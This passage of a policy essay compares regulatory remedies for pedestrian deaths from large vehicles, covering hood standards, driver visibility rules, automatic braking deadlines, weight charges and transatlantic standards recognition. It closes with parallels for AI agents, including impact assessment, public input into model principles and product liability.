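Unlike a rating, which rewards a good design, a standard keeps a bad one off the market. Under UN Regulation 127, which the EU applies, engineers fire dummy heads at a car's hood at 35 kilometers an hour and measure how abruptly the heads stop. Manufacturers can pass by leaving space between the hood and the engine so the metal can bend, or by fitting a hood that pops up when the car hits someone.

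In September 2024 NHTSA proposed a similar standard for cars, SUVs and pickups with weight ratings up to 10,000 pounds, and estimated that it would save 67 lives a year. The proposal looks unlikely to become binding soon. According to the law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), NHTSA spent the first half of 2026 pursuing regulatory relief for manufacturers. In January it asked for comments on which existing standards no longer serve a meaningful safety purpose.

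The proposal would soften hoods but not lower them, which would do little for a man hit in the chest by the front edge of a truck. It also follows a global rule that, as *Relationship between Pedestrian Headform Tests and Injury and Fatality Rates* (2013) notes, limits head tests to the hood, while Euro NCAP also tests the windshield and the A-pillars. A manufacturer could therefore thicken a pillar to strengthen the roof without doing worse on the hood test.

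A limit on hood height would address the problem more directly. In July 2024 Representative Mary Gay Scanlon introduced the Pedestrian Protection Act, which would have required NHTSA to set standards for hood height and visibility. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. In Europe, the campaign group T&E has called for capping the hood height of new cars at 85 centimeters from 2035.

ETSC's *Two new studies underline road safety risk of ever-larger cars* (2026) reports T&E's forecast that the average European hood will be 86.2 centimeters high in 2040 if present trends continue, or 80.6 centimeters if new cars return to their 2010 to 2015 size. T&E estimates that continued growth would cause about 2,600 additional deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users from 2026 to 2040, including 79 children. The estimate comes from a campaign group's model and depends on 15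 more years of steady growth.

### What the driver can see

UN Regulation 167 sets a minimum for how much truck drivers can see directly, without mirrors or cameras. In the EU it has covered new designs since January 7, 2026, and it will cover all new trucks of the relevant types from January 2029. GAO reports that some manufacturers may have to lower their windshields, dashboards and cabs, a major investment because a cab design can stay in use for 30 years.

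London also regulates trucks already on the road. Its transport agency rates trucks over 12 tonnes from zero to five stars by how well the driver can see people nearby, and every such truck needs a permit. From 2019, trucks with no stars had to carry extra safety equipment. In 2024 the agency extended this to trucks with fewer than three stars and required better equipment, including sensors that detect pedestrians and cyclists. Cameras that read license plates catch trucks without permits.

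The equipment costs about £1,500 ($2,000) per truck, and small operators complained about the price and late specifications. In roadside checks, police found the correct equipment on about three quarters of trucks. The London system is evidence that a regulator can measure visibility, but London officials told GAO that they don't yet know whether the standard has reduced deaths. They plan a full review in 2028.

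Euro NCAP expects to add visibility tests for cars in 2029. The United States has not yet chosen a way to measure visibility, and in July 2026 GAO recommended that the Department of Transportation choose one for cars and trucks. The department agreed, and GAO lists the recommendation as open. The department's research should finish in 2027 but leaves out medium and heavy trucks.

GAO also recommended that the department fully analyze the risks of poor visibility to pedestrians and cyclists and act on them. The department refused, arguing that GAO had made three flawed assumptions:

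- that the data needed to isolate the effect of visibility already exist
- that poorer visibility creates a measurable and unreasonable risk in real traffic
- that changes in policy could reduce the risk

GAO replied that it was asking the department to examine these points, not assuming the answers. The department is right that the data are poor, but IIHS researchers have still linked blind zones to crashes, so a federal department could presumably collect the data it needs. If the department won't study a risk until someone has measured it, the answer to question 1 will stay the same.

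### Automatic braking

Automatic braking can protect people both inside and outside the car. In 2024 NHTSA ordered manufacturers to put it on nearly all new cars and light trucks. The systems must brake for vehicles ahead at up to 90 miles an hour and for pedestrians at up to 45, and they must pass pedestrian tests in the dark. The dark tests are especially valuable because existing systems hardly help at night.

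On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, 2025 models still struggled at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. According to Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, the group found the decision "particularly confounding" because the government was also speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking.

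In 2024 NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. If every car on the road complies two years later than it otherwise would, the delay will lead to about 720 more deaths, spread over the many years it takes to replace old cars. Fewer people will die if manufacturers improve their systems early. GAO reports that NHTSA may change the requirements as well as the date. NHTSA is asking for evidence on unexpected braking, which is a reasonable concern, but poor performance in the dark is a reason to keep the night tests.

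### Charges for size

A charge on large vehicles makes their owners pay for some of the danger they create. In a 2014 study, Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer measured the harm heavy vehicles do to people in other cars and considered a per-mile tax that rises with vehicle weight. They found that a gasoline tax of about 97 cents a gallon would have a similar effect on most vehicles.

Washington, D.C., already charges by weight, from $72 a year to register a car under 3,500 pounds to $500 for one of 6,000 pounds or more. In October 2024 Paris tripled the price of street parking for visitors' heavy cars, to 18 euros an hour in the center. It is too early to tell whether either charge has prevented injuries.

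Charging by weight makes sense if the goal is to protect people in other cars. But the height of the front end matters far more for pedestrians, and a low electric sedan can weigh more than a tall gasoline SUV. A weight charge could push some buyers toward the vehicle that is more dangerous to pedestrians.

### Accepting each other's standards

In August 2025 the United States and the EU announced that they intended to recognize each other's car standards. At present, a manufacturer must show that a model meets European requirements, including the pedestrian tests, before selling it throughout the EU. If the EU accepted American standards as equivalent, the manufacturer could sell a pickup there that had never passed those tests.

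ETSC, a European road safety group, warned against this in June 2026. It reports that European sales of large American-style pickups rose 20 percent in 2024. Matthew Avery of Euro NCAP told WardsAuto that the protection American car bodies give pedestrians is "well below our standards."

U.S. recognition of European standards could help Americans, because carmakers could then sell the adaptive headlights common in Europe in the United States without redesigning them. NHTSA already plans to align its lighting rules with international ones, which would allow those headlights in without sending untested pickups to Europe.

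### Who pays for these remedies

A flat charge based on vehicle weight takes a larger share of income from a low-paid builder with a pickup than from a lawyer with the same truck. Paris exempts some tradespeople, and a similar exemption would spare the builder the charge but leave his truck as dangerous as before. A design standard for new vehicles costs him nothing until he replaces his truck, and by then the used trucks on sale may be safer for people outside them.

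Stricter standards can also raise prices and keep old cars on the road longer. The strength of this objection depends on the remedy. Paine examined pedestrian tests by ANCAP, the Australasian rating program, from 2001 to 2017. The average score rose from 7.5 to 25, which he associates with a 21 percent lower risk of serious injury. He thinks many of the changes need not add much to a car's cost or spoil its looks if designers plan for them early. Redesigning a truck cab is much more expensive, so the objection is stronger against direct-vision rules.

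None of these remedies requires weakening occupant protection, which would also lead to deaths. Automatic braking and better headlights help people inside and outside the car, and a softer hood doesn't make occupants less safe. A visibility standard could conflict with roof strength, though better steel eases the problem.

Weight charges need more care, because adding weight to a car lighter than the average of about 4,000 pounds does protect the people in it. Washington's fee first rises at 3,500 pounds, which is a little too low by that measure. Automatic braking and pedestrian-friendly front ends best avoid all three objections, as long as manufacturers have time to design them in.

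### What carries over to AI systems

Crash laboratories use a dummy head to represent the pedestrian. Developers of AI agents have no standard equivalent, but Anthropic's Project Deal came close by measuring how much people lost when the other side had a stronger model. The EU's AI Act requires some organizations, including public bodies and lenders, to assess certain high-risk systems before first using them. They must identify the groups a system is likely to affect and the harm it could do them. This makes question 1 a legal requirement, but only for the uses the Act lists. It probably wouldn't cover a private customer's booking agent.

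People outside could also have a say in design, as Hin-Yan Liu recommends for self-driving cars. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans, not just paying customers, to propose and vote on principles for a language model, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. But the participants voted on general principles, and a patient who has never heard of booking agents is unlikely to propose a rule about them.

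Liability applies after harm is done, but the prospect of paying compensation gives developers a reason to prevent it. American courts have let bystanders sue carmakers since the 1960s. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, anyone injured by a defective product can claim compensation, even if they didn't buy it.

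That would help a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty software, but it would do little for the patients at the clinics. The directive covers injury and damage to property or data, not a longer wait, and an agent that books eight appointments for its user is arguably not defective. Even under a broader law, hardly anyone would sue over a loss of 30 cents. When many people are each harmed so little, a limit on bookings would work better than a right to compensation.
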